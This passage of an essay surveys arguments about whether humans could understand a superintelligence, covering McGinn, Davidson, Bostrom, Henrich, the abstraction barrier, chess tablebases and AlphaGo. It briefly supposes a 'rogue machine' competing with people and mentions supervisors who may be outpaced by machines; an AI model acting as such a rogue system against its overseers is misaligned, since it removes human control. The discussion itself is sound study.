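McGinn (1993) later acknowledged that his general hypothesis about philosophical problems could not be demonstrated in the way people would naturally demand. He asked readers to give it "mere respect".

### Theories that nobody finds intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn conflates two different failures. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something (representational closure), or they might have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively (psychological closure). They say McGinn's evidence mostly shows that people are baffled, which does not show that they could not produce a true theory. This is a fair criticism of his appeal to what readers can imagine, but less so of his argument about how scientists introduce concepts.

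Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but mathematicians can work out its properties. Moving a square at right angles to itself produces a cube with 12 edges: four from the square's starting position, four from its final position, and four traced out by its corners. A cube has eight corners, so moving it in a fourth direction gives 12 + 12 + 8, or 32 edges. The same reasoning gives 80 for the five-dimensional version. Someone who follows this can explain the answer and extend it to new cases, so she understands it even if she can't picture the shape.

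Psychological closure can also be much more serious than being unable to picture what a theory describes. Vlerick and Boudry allow that people might possess a true theory that no one could grasp at all, and they count this as a success for science because the theory would still represent the world correctly. But if a superior mind had supplied the theory, people could use it without understanding why it was true, which is exactly what worries those who expect a superintelligence to be incomprehensible.

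Boudry and colleagues think tools and metaphors make permanent closure of either kind unlikely. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into signals people can see or hear, and mathematics and computers let climate scientists model a system too complex to model unaided. Groups of scientists also understand things no member could alone. Metaphors can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had earlier explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Even McGinn's Humean mind might understand more than he allows, because Hume thought people could recombine their ideas, and the idea of a molecule is roughly the idea of a very small ball.

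Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that, as people approach any limit on understanding, each step would take more effort than the last, but no particular step would be impossible. Students of quantum mechanics seem to progress like this. Beginners have to trust the calculations, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who claims cognitive closure must show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help.

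Nobody has met that demand, but that doesn't establish that humans can understand everything, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may never be fully comprehended. Metaphors work by comparing something to what people already understand, and a truth might not resemble anything familiar closely enough for a comparison to help. Progress could also become so slow that it stops in practice. If the first advance took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the tenth would take 512 years.

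### Could anyone recognise a scheme beyond ours?

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of concepts wholly beyond ours makes sense. In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he asked what evidence there could be of a language we could not translate even in part. Suppose explorers meet creatures that make complicated noises. To treat the noises as speech, the explorers must be able to work out some of what the creatures believe and mean, which is already a start on translating them. If they can't translate anything, they have no reason to think the noises are a language.

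Davidson also argued that we cannot call the creatures' statements true but untranslatable, because our understanding of what makes a foreign sentence true depends on translating it. He did not think partial translation could reveal a clear difference in concepts either. People can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of shared beliefs, and there is then no sharp line between having different concepts and having different opinions.

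Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with the case of people whose mental age never exceeds nine. They share many concepts with other adults, including existence and truth, but will never understand general relativity. Nagel suggested that beings might exist who can understand things we never could, just as other adults can understand relativity and these people cannot. If everyone else disappeared, relativity would still be true, so a philosopher with a mental age of nine who concluded that no truth was beyond her would be mistaken.

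Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this reply incomplete. It explains why most people naturally believe in truths beyond us, but it does not address philosophers' reasons for departing from that view. Nagel's case also involves people who can translate much of what others say, so it shows only that some truths can be out of reach despite a large shared vocabulary, not that anyone could recognise a wholly untranslatable language. Deutsch could object that even these people lack only speed and memory.

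In Edward's own example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate on the board, but she cannot follow. Tests show that she will only ever understand simpler positions. She has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate, but she can't put them together. So Davidson could be right that our language can state every truth, yet there could still be truths we would never understand, even if a superior mind explained them using only words we know.

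### Questions and answers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks it counts against McGinn that people puzzle over consciousness, while monkeys don't puzzle over electrons. In Dennett's view, someone who understands a question has already started to answer it. In a 2017 book that Boudry and colleagues quote, he says that people who frame a supposedly unanswerable question "set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

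History offers some support for Dennett. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never know, because they could not collect samples. Within about 25 years, chemists and physicists had found that the colours missing from sunlight reveal which elements the Sun contains. But Comte thought people lacked only access to the stars, since they already had the concept of a chemical element.

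McGinn's Humean mind shows why Dennett's objection is not a proof. Such a mind can ask why hot gas pushes harder but cannot form the concept that the answer requires. Being able to ask a question is still evidence that one could understand the answer, but it is weaker evidence when the question only describes something puzzling and doesn't indicate what an answer would look like. The objection also doesn't apply to truths that people can't ask about at all.

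### Wolpert's argument that language itself is narrow

The physicist David Wolpert makes the strongest recent case for limits in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He is interested in truths that people cannot even conceive of, rather than things they can conceive of but will never know, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had. A single-celled paramecium cannot understand the answers to our questions, and it also has no notion of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires other mental tools, as basic as asking questions, that humans can't imagine.

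Part of his case is evolutionary. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so he expects natural selection to have left humans with little more ability than their ancestors needed. He also offers what he calls a crude statistical argument. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality fully, so we probably do too. He refers to Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n cases in a row with the same result, the probability that the next case will match them is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are an exception would be about one in a billion.

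That argument would also make it almost certain that humans have never written down a law of physics, because no other species has. It assumes that humans are like other species, but they already differ in the relevant respect.

Wolpert's argument from language is harder to answer. All human mathematics, like human speech, consists of finite sequences of symbols from a finite set, and physicists state their theories in mathematics. Some writers think it fortunate that people have a language suited to describing the laws of nature. Wolpert compares them to ants that can describe the universe only in scent trails and congratulate themselves on having just the right ability. Perhaps our mathematics seems so effective because we notice only the parts of reality it can describe.

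Writing, computers and institutions have greatly enlarged the abilities people began with, but Wolpert doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability. For example, mathematicians can write about infinitely long proofs, but only in finite sentences. He thinks these sentences refer to infinite structures without letting anyone grasp them directly.

A restriction on form need not restrict content much, though, since a shopping list and the theory of relativity can use the same alphabet. If Bekenstein's limit on information storage is right, someone could in principle write out the contents of any physical mind as a finite string. Digital computers also work with finite strings, so an AI running on them would have the same restriction we do. Wolpert could reply that Bekenstein's limit is part of human physics, and that reality may contain processes no human theory describes. He mentions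 the possibility of machines that exceed any ordinary computer, but nobody has built one, and it is unclear whether anyone could.

### Evidence for what nobody can conceive

Wolpert admits that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so if he is right, it may leave out something that would refute it. He answers that mathematicians still trust their proofs, although Kurt Gödel showed that they can't prove their own axioms consistent without adding further ones. The mere possibility of an unimaginable refutation is no reason to reject an argument, but by the same standard, we shouldn't believe in unimaginable truths merely because they are possible.

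Nobody can give an example of a truth that people can't conceive of, since anyone who stated and understood it would have conceived of it. But people can sometimes show that things of a certain kind exist without being able to identify one. There are far fewer short programs than strings of a million bits, so more than 99.9% of those strings have a Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the string) of at least 999,990 bits. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that the usual axioms of mathematics, if consistent, are too simple to prove this about any particular string.

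So the general claim that some truths are beyond us makes sense, and someone could in principle find good evidence for it. But the claim about strings rests on counting strings and programs, and no one has a comparable count of the concepts a human mind could form or the concepts reality requires. Chomsky hoped that the study of the mind would chart its powers and limits. That would help with counting the concepts we could form, but it would not reveal what lay outside those limits.

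Wolpert suggests that we might ask other minds, such as extraterrestrials or our own biological or artificial successors, whether some things are beyond us. He thinks successors with a wider range of thought are likely within 50 to 100 years. Their word alone would not settle the question. A theory would be better evidence if it made correct predictions in many fields and its inventors could teach it to one another but not to any human, even after decades of trying. People would then have to find out whether the theory was closed to them or just very long. Length would be the more likely explanation if more time, notes and division of labour brought steady progress, and closure would be more likely if they brought none.

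### What a superior mind could know

McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where minds of another kind could solve a problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. He left open which applies to consciousness. If its closure is absolute, a superintelligence could not solve the problem either. If it is relative, more intelligence of our own kind would still not help. McGinn says our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still fail, as long as they based their concepts of the physical world and of the mind on perception and introspection. By his reasoning, a superintelligence that was a faster human-like mind, or many such minds working together, would have the same limit. A mind without that limit would have to form concepts differently, perhaps by thinking about brains as we think about numbers.

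A superior mind might also be closed to things that people grasp easily. McGinn holds that no one can form the concept of an experience without having had experiences of that kind. On this view, people blind from birth cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. If he is right, a mind with no experiences like ours would not fully understand human experience, however much physics it knew.

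If a superior mind held true theories that were closed to humans, it could not teach them to people, although people might still be able to check some of their consequences. McGinn's Humean mind, as he describes it, would be in the same position as these people if it met a physicist. She could predict that warming a sealed flask of gas from 27°C to 57°C would raise the pressure by about 10%, and the Humean mind could confirm this with a gauge. After enough trials it could learn that pressure rises in proportion to the temperature above −273°C, and use this rule without her help. But it would not know why the rule holds, so it would have no reason to expect the rule to fail in a highly compressed gas, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them begin to matter, unless the physicist warned it.

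## The qualitative gap between kinds of mind

McGinn's Humean mind is imaginary, but other animals are real examples of minds that cannot grasp things people grasp easily. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses them to explain how a machine could think better than people and not merely faster. The gap between a chimpanzee and a person seems to be qualitative, meaning that more time, more memory or more chimpanzees would not close it. Even a million chimpanzees with a million years and a way to keep notes would presumably never work out why there are tides. If the gap between us and a machine were of the same kind, we could not understand some of its thoughts, however patiently it explained them.

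### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and a chimpanzee's about 400. Humans have some 86 billion nerve cells in their brains, and chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion. The two brains have the same main parts in the same arrangement, and the ancestors of the two species separated only six or seven million years ago. Yet chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while humans have split the atom. The argument from this comparison runs as follows:

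1. No amount of time or training would enable a chimpanzee to understand what an ordinary person understands.
2. A fairly small difference between the two brains is responsible.
3. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the best possible one.
4. So a further difference, perhaps also small, could produce a mind that stands to us as we stand to chimpanzees.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Starting in 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word. Later researchers taught apes a few hundred signs or symbols but hardly any grammar.

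In support of the third premise, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Our ancestors started one about as soon as they were clever enough, so there is no reason to think evolution had already reached a peak.

Bostrom thinks that specific features of the human brain's architecture explain the gap, because elephants have larger brains than we do but lack comparable abilities. But most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in reasoning, has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who made many of these counts, found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Our brains may therefore be little more than enlarged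 ape brains. This would support Bostrom's conclusion, because it would mean that adding more of the same brain tissue can produce a difference in kind, and engineers can add hardware to a computer much more easily than evolution can enlarge a skull.

The step to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument because it generalizes from a single case. Small changes to a brain might have had enormous effects only in that case.

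Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a familiar tune or hear a wrong note, although their hearing and general intelligence are normal. Most people therefore have a talent that depends on special circuitry and not just on a large brain. Bostrom infers that there may be other talents that no human has, and that a machine with no more computing power than a brain could gain a great deal from them. This is plausible, but people with amusia can still understand what they cannot easily perceive. They can learn what pitch is, read a score and find the wrong note with an electronic tuner.

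### The range of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, argues that people misjudge how much minds can differ because they have met only one kind. In his example, a complex piece of mental machinery needs ten gene variants to work together, and half the population carries each of them. If people inherit the variants independently, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten, and that person's children usually lack some. Natural selection can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone already has. Yudkowsky concludes that all healthy people have brains of the same design, with minor variations.

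Yudkowsky would put Albert Einstein very close to a person of well below average ability on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees. The distance looks large to us because we usually compare people with one another. He thinks all human minds occupy a tiny region in the space of possible mind designs, and that an artificial mind could lie far outside it.

The genetic argument is sound, but a wide range of possible designs does not show that any of them would be incomprehensible to us. Most possible arrangements of matter don't think at all, and all those that think well in our world have to deal with the same physics.

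The comparison with Einstein also gives some reason to think humans could understand a superintelligence. Almost nobody could have discovered the theory of relativity, but thousands of students learn it every year. People therefore differ much more in what they can discover than in what they can understand. If a superintelligence differed from Einstein as he differed from a competent physics student, we might be able to learn its discoveries even if we could never have made them. The comparison with chimpanzees is more worrying because a chimpanzee can't learn relativity even when taught.

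### Language and culture as a threshold

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich interprets the comparison with chimpanzees differently. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people owe their dominance less to individual brainpower than to culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861 its leaders ran short of food in a region where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a fern, as the Yandruwandha did, but apparently without the full preparation that removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

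Henrich also relies on an experiment, published in 2007, in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tasks about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%. In social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees about 36%. Adults would do far better than chimpanzees in both kinds of task, but they have had many years of learning from others. The result suggests that people begin with a special ability to learn from one another and acquire much of their advantage in other tasks later.

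On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to pass on knowledge faster than they lost it. People with brains much like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and modern science about 400. Brains cannot have changed enough in the last 12,000 years to explain these advances. Genewein and colleagues likewise think that culture and the division of labour have recently increased what people can do much more than genes have. They remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm to survive, even if he had every earlier physics text.

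The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a further reason for caution in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Chimpanzees are unsurprisingly bad at developing technology, because evolution never selected them for it. People are also better at the things chimpanzees did evolve to do, but less dramatically. Once culture became useful to our ancestors, natural selection started to favour the abilities it required, and those abilities improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version of a system useful, so Christiano doesn't expect them to suddenly start pursuing an important ability they had neglected. His argument is mainly about how abruptly AI will improve, though, and a system could still become qualitatively different from us by small steps, as our ancestors presumably did from theirs.

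The two readings lead to different predictions about what people could learn from a machine. If brain architecture explains the gap and can go on improving, a sufficiently advanced machine should have some ideas that no person can learn, even with the best teacher and decades of practice. If language and culture were a threshold humans have already crossed, such ideas should be rare or absent. People might need years to learn what a machine had found, but more time and better explanations should bring steady progress.

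The evidence from the past does not settle which account is right. Gua's upbringing shows that culture alone does not turn an ape into a person, so crossing the threshold required changes to the brain. The long delay before farming shows that those changes were not enough by themselves. Henrich's account therefore explains the comparison with chimpanzees without assuming a series of ever higher kinds of mind, which removes much of the support for the last step of Bostrom's argument. But it cannot rule out a second threshold, because nobody has observed a mind that has crossed one.

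### Human constraints and digital advantages

If there is a second threshold, it might come from the physical differences between brains and computers. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips perform billions of steps. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and signals in a cable travel more than a million times as fast. Evolution could not easily have made brains much larger, because the brain already uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy and a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis. The size of a data centre is limited mainly by money and electricity.

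The psychologist Thomas Griffiths argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that people have limited time, computation and communication, and that much of what we think of as intelligence is a way of coping with these limits.

A human life lasts less than a million hours, so people have to learn from few examples. A person who needed thousands of encounters with tigers to learn to recognise one would not have survived long enough to do so. Machines can learn from far more experience. Griffiths notes that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on over 400 billion tokens of text, which he compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous talking.

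Because a brain has a fixed amount of computing power, people break large problems into smaller ones. A Rubik's cube has about 4 × 10^19 positions, and researchers used a great deal of computing to prove that any of them can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers need around 50, because they use methods with intermediate goals, such as completing one side first. A short booklet can explain these methods. The shortest solutions have little such structure, so a person watching one sees a seemingly random series of turns that ends with a solved cube. She can check every move but may find no reason for it except that a search found no shorter solution.

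People also cannot copy one brain's contents into another. They make up for this with language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. Speech carries roughly 39 bits of information a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages. At that rate, reading a one-terabyte trained AI system aloud would take about 6,500 years. A fast network connection can transmit it in under two minutes, and the receiving computer can then do everything the original could.

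Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. These systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, and hold more in memory. They can also move to different hardware, make exact copies of themselves, and share what they learn directly. A group of identical systems could each practise a different task and then combine the resulting adjustments, so that every member acquired all the skills.

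Most of these are differences in amount. More time would make up for slower thinking, and more memory for a smaller store of facts. Exact copying can produce many machines with the same knowledge, but a large enough group of people could reach a similar position by training for years. None of these advantages looks like a qualitative gap on its own.

Direct sharing is harder to classify. Human knowledge accumulates mostly in forms that people can teach, because whatever nobody can explain or demonstrate tends to die with the person who knew it. Machines that copy skills from one another don't have this limit, so they could build one skill on another for many generations without putting any of them into words. Griffiths expects that machines able to transfer data directly may lack teaching and language. People who later asked for an explanation might find that none had ever existed and that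 somebody would have to construct one from scratch.

Machines also have better access to their own design than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can change their programs and hardware plans, which play the role of genes, much faster than evolution can change genes. If other kinds of thinking exist, this access gives machines a way to reach them that people lack, though it isn't itself a new kind of thinking.

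### Whether "super-equipped" is enough

Some critics prefer the term "super-equipped intelligence" to "superintelligence". They argue that faster processing, a larger memory and perfect copies are equipment, and that a mind with them performs the same mental operations as ours with better resources. They conclude that people should worry about familiar mistakes happening at great speed and on a huge scale rather than about thoughts that nobody could follow.

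This objection is fair against anyone who concludes from the advantages of computers that a machine would think in ways beyond us. But Bostrom and others define superintelligence by performance, so a system could be superintelligent without thinking in a new way.

The objection also proves too much, because humans could likewise count as super-equipped chimpanzees, with three times as many nerve cells in much the same arrangement. Someone who knew only about the extra cells would have had no reason to expect physics or poetry from them. Whether more equipment amounts to a new kind of mind depends on what it makes possible, so calling a mind "super-equipped" doesn't rule out a difference in kind.

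Defenders of the "super-equipped" view sometimes add, wrongly, that an answer nobody could explain to a human, even with unlimited time, would be a kind of noise rather than intelligent. If a machine designed a drug by some inexplicable route and the drug cured 95% of patients in a careful trial, there would be no reason to call the design noise.

### Minds that do not fit on one scale

Bostrom's comparison assumes that minds can be ranked from lower to higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any single scale can rank them. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

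Suppose one system scores 9 on a first task and 2 on a second, while another scores 4 and 6. If the tasks count equally, the first system has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If the second task counts double, the second system leads by about 5.3 to 4.3. The scores don't show which weighting is correct.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose a different distinction, between familiar and strange intelligence. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar means. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, though even an octopus has to find food and a mate. They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered so far, because it has a different architecture and did not evolve to survive. A chatbot can be outwardly familiar, because it writes like a person, but inwardly strange.

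They illustrate this with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Changes too slight for people to notice can make a classifier give a ridiculous answer. Many researchers saw this as a sign that the programs had learned nothing real. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in 2019. They altered pictures in this way so that a classifier would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the mistaken answer. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On a standard set with ten categories, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

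The new classifier could have learned this only from the slight alterations, so they must have contained real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs. Noah Smith conjectured that machines might exploit regularities too diffuse for people to grasp, and this is at least a modest example of regularities that people don't see. But it doesn't show that nobody could understand them, since researchers discovered the patterns and can study them with instruments, as they do ultraviolet light.

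The concept of strange intelligence separates being different in kind from being superior, which the comparison with chimpanzees conflates. A system could have concepts that we lack and still be worse than us at most tasks. Even chimpanzees and people do not fit neatly on one scale. In 2007, Japanese researchers reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered the positions of numerals flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second more accurately than university students did. Later studies, however, found that people did about as well as Ayumu after practice.

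The absence of a single scale does not rule out superintelligence, because a machine that was better than people at every task would come out ahead under any weighting of the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it more likely that AI systems will always have some weaknesses that we do not, as long as their architecture differs from ours. Their argument against a single scale does not establish this prediction. They also warn against treating a foolish mistake as proof that a system is unintelligent, since people fall for optical illusions. This matters for supervision, because a machine that miscounts the letters in a word might still be far ahead of its supervisor at other tasks.

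### People with AI as the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing machines with unaided people. They argue that people today differ little in biology from their remote ancestors. Knowledge and tools have made modern people so much more capable that they are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more such tool, so the question for them is whether a machine could outperform people who are using AI.

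This correction is useful when the worry is about power, because a company whose staff work with AI systems is a much stronger competitor for a rogue machine than the same staff without them. But the comparison only helps while the people contribute something. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point at which a system working alone does virtually as well as the same system working with a large group of people. Beyond that point, people with AI would be no stronger than AI alone. They prefer their other definition, partly because people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

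The comparison is less useful on the question of understanding, because people can get results from a tool without being able to explain them, as biologists do with AlphaFold.

### Whether machines can form new concepts

The argument so far depends on machines being able to acquire concepts people lack. Alexander Lerchner, one of the Google DeepMind researchers who wrote *From AGI to ASI*, doubts that today's kind of system can do this. Genewein and colleagues call his hypothesis the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from text and other products of human thought, which already divide the world into concepts such as force, cause and gene. The models may be able to recombine these concepts skilfully but unable to invent new basic ones.

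Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as a modern one, all of it written before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test in 2025. He asked whether an AI system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said that AI systems in 2025 could not.

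Lerchner's own reason for expecting a barrier is philosophical. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation does not happen in a machine by itself, because voltages count as symbols only when an experiencing agent treats them that way. He thinks concepts also require experience. People form the concept of red by seeing many red things and extracting what those experiences have in common. A program can group pictures of red things, but he regards the result as a cluster of numbers, not a concept. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces these ideas to earlier writers, including John Searle and Alfred Korzybski, who warned against confusing a map with the territory it represents.

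Even if Lerchner is right about experience, the barrier doesn't follow. His definition implies that a machine without experience has no concepts, but it leaves open what the machine can do with its clusters. If a program sorted patients into two groups that no doctor had ever distinguished, and the groups responded to different drugs, the discovery would be just as useful whether or not the program had a concept in Lerchner's sense. The barrier would limit what machines can achieve only if some discoveries required an experiencing mind, and that claim needs evidence.

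*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues more formally for a similar conclusion. It represents a model's training data as a set of input-output pairs and holds that the model's knowledge is strictly confined within a boundary set by those data. How much this limits the model depends on what "confined" means. A pocket calculator can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, because it uses a rule rather than a list of answers. If a model learns rules from its data, their consequences can extend far beyond the examples. A model that runs experiments also receives information that was not in its training data.

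In *Nothing from Something*, the most direct experiment so far, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a small language model could discover the number zero. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4, using only the digits 1 to 9 on the left-hand side. The symbol 0 appeared only in the answers, as part of larger numbers such as 10. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. Some of the models had first learned English from a large collection of web text, with arithmetic symbols removed and most numerals turned into words.

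The models failed with zero, whether or not they had learned English first, but they had no such trouble with other digits when the researchers left those out in a similar way. After training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, the models improved substantially, and those that had learned English needed only about half as many examples as the others.

The failure supports the idea of an abstraction barrier, but the improvement shows that the barrier did not limit what the models could learn. In this respect they resemble people. Zeng and colleagues note that the Babylonians marked an empty place in a numeral, but that the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta did not define zero as a number until about 2,400 years later, in AD 628. Children now learn it at school. The models were also tiny by present standards, since the largest had 124 million parameters and the largest version of Llama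 3.1 has more than 3,000 times as many.

Zeng and colleagues recall Jerry Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than those they already have, because they could not state the hypothesis they would need to test. If sound, the argument would apply to people as well as machines, yet people seem to have acquired the concept of zero. The psychologist Susan Carey suggests that people learn such concepts by using a word or symbol as a placeholder before they know what it means, as children recite "one, two, three" before they can count out three sweets. Language models have many such placeholders, which may be why learning English helped.

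Researchers have also begun to build models like the pre-Newtonian one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports on models trained on text up to a cutoff date and tested on 2,344 historical events from before and after it. A correct answer about a later event suggests that newer text has leaked into the training data. Any test of discovery would need to rule out such leaks, but doing so does not show whether a model can make discoveries. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on astronomy from before Copernicus, with explicit references to the Earth circling the Sun removed. Their output was too unstable to support strong claims about whether they could form a coherent new picture of the heavens. Far too little writing survives from before Newton to train a model as large as today's, so a model might fail only because it had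 too little training data.

The best evidence against a strict barrier comes from systems that have found mathematical results absent from their training data, including many in 2026. Genewein and colleagues respond by using the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, and transformative creativity produces a new framework. They argue that AI's achievements so far belong mostly to the first two kinds. A theorem can be new without using any new concepts, so proving many theorems does not show that a system could have invented calculus. But most human scientists never invent anything like calculus either, and the line between a very good combination and a new framework is unclear.

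Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways around the barrier. Many systems working together might become superintelligent even if each stayed within human concepts. Alternatively, systems could learn directly from cameras, instruments and experiments, and form their own concepts from what they find. They would then have to test new ideas against the world, which would slow them down because physical processes such as chemical reactions take time.

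These two routes have very different consequences for human understanding. Systems that kept to human concepts would produce discoveries made of familiar parts, which people could in principle learn piece by piece, even if the discoveries were extremely long. If a system formed its concepts from raw measurements, there would be no particular reason to expect them to match ours. A model that learns chemistry from textbooks will describe substances as acids and bases because chemists do. One that learned from millions of instrument readings might instead sort them by a property that depends on thousands of readings at once and that chemists have never named or used.

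## Superhuman results in games and mathematics

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without using any human games. It is a small example of a system that forms its concepts from its own experience. Machines have also surpassed the best human Go players, and in 2026 they began to settle famous problems in mathematics. These fields provide some evidence on whether people can predict a superhuman result, check it, follow it or understand why it holds.

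### Perfect play in chess endings

When seven or fewer pieces remain on a chessboard, counting the kings, a computer can play perfectly by looking up each move in an endgame tablebase, a table that gives the outcome of every possible position. To build one, a program lists all the arrangements of the pieces and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. Working backwards, it then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. It repeats this until no marks change.

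Chess endgame tables for up to seven pieces cover about 420 trillion positions. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. The chess writer Tim Krabbé called the moves in an earlier record, a 262-move win, "beyond comprehension", and thought a grandmaster would play such endings no better than a beginner. The moves seem aimless for long stretches, and nobody can say what a given move achieves except that it brings the win one move closer.

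Gwern regards such moves as brute facts. They are best only because of how the whole tree of continuations happens to turn out, whereas many moves in ordinary chess have a simpler explanation, such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once). He thinks even an arbitrarily intelligent mind could not understand them, just as it could not say why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. If he is right, the tablebase contains no insight that people are missing.

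David Manheim replied that finding these moves takes exhaustive search rather than greater intelligence. Search also soon reaches the physical limits of computation. An eighth piece would multiply the number of positions by about 90, and there are far more possible viruses and microscopic machines than chess positions. Manheim is more concerned about good intuitions that people cannot follow, because a mind with them would not need to search everything.

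Gwern's claim is plausible but unproven. A program of a few hundred lines can generate the whole table, so the table has low Kolmogorov complexity, and anyone who knows how the program works understands why its results are correct. Particular moves still seem to lack an explanation that is both short and quick to apply. One participant in the discussion with Manheim suggested that an elegant way of looking at these endings might exist, and that present AI is too poor at modelling human readers to write the textbook.

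People have learned a good deal from tablebases. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves, playing against a tablebase made by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but the program defended in ways that no human opponent would have tried, and Browne failed. After a couple of weeks of study he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote several books of principles he had extracted from tablebases. Principles like these cover many positions, but people can only look up the rest.

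### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. The move astonished the commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. Teachers had long advised against such moves because they let the opponent take too much secure territory along the side. AlphaGo's network, which had first learned from human games, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play there.

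Go players soon found reasons for the move. The stone worked with others across the board and gave AlphaGo influence in the centre that was worth more than the territory it conceded. Professionals now play similar moves. They have also adopted a very early invasion of the corner that textbooks used to condemn because it gives the opponent a strong wall of stones facing the centre. The programs showed that the wall can be worth less than people had thought, for a reason a club player can follow. If the invader leaves out a few customary moves at the end, the wall keeps some weaknesses.

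In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues, including Thomas Griffiths, measured how superhuman programs affected professional Go. They used one such program to evaluate 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals made markedly better decisions and tried new moves more often. Some of the improvement could come from memorised openings. An earlier study by Shin and two other colleagues suggests that records of AlphaGo's games helped players little, and that they benefited most once freely available programs let them see the variations a program had considered.

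A program that is superhuman at Go can lack knowledge that amateurs have. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. Their program learned to build a loose ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups, and KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied this method and understood it well enough to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

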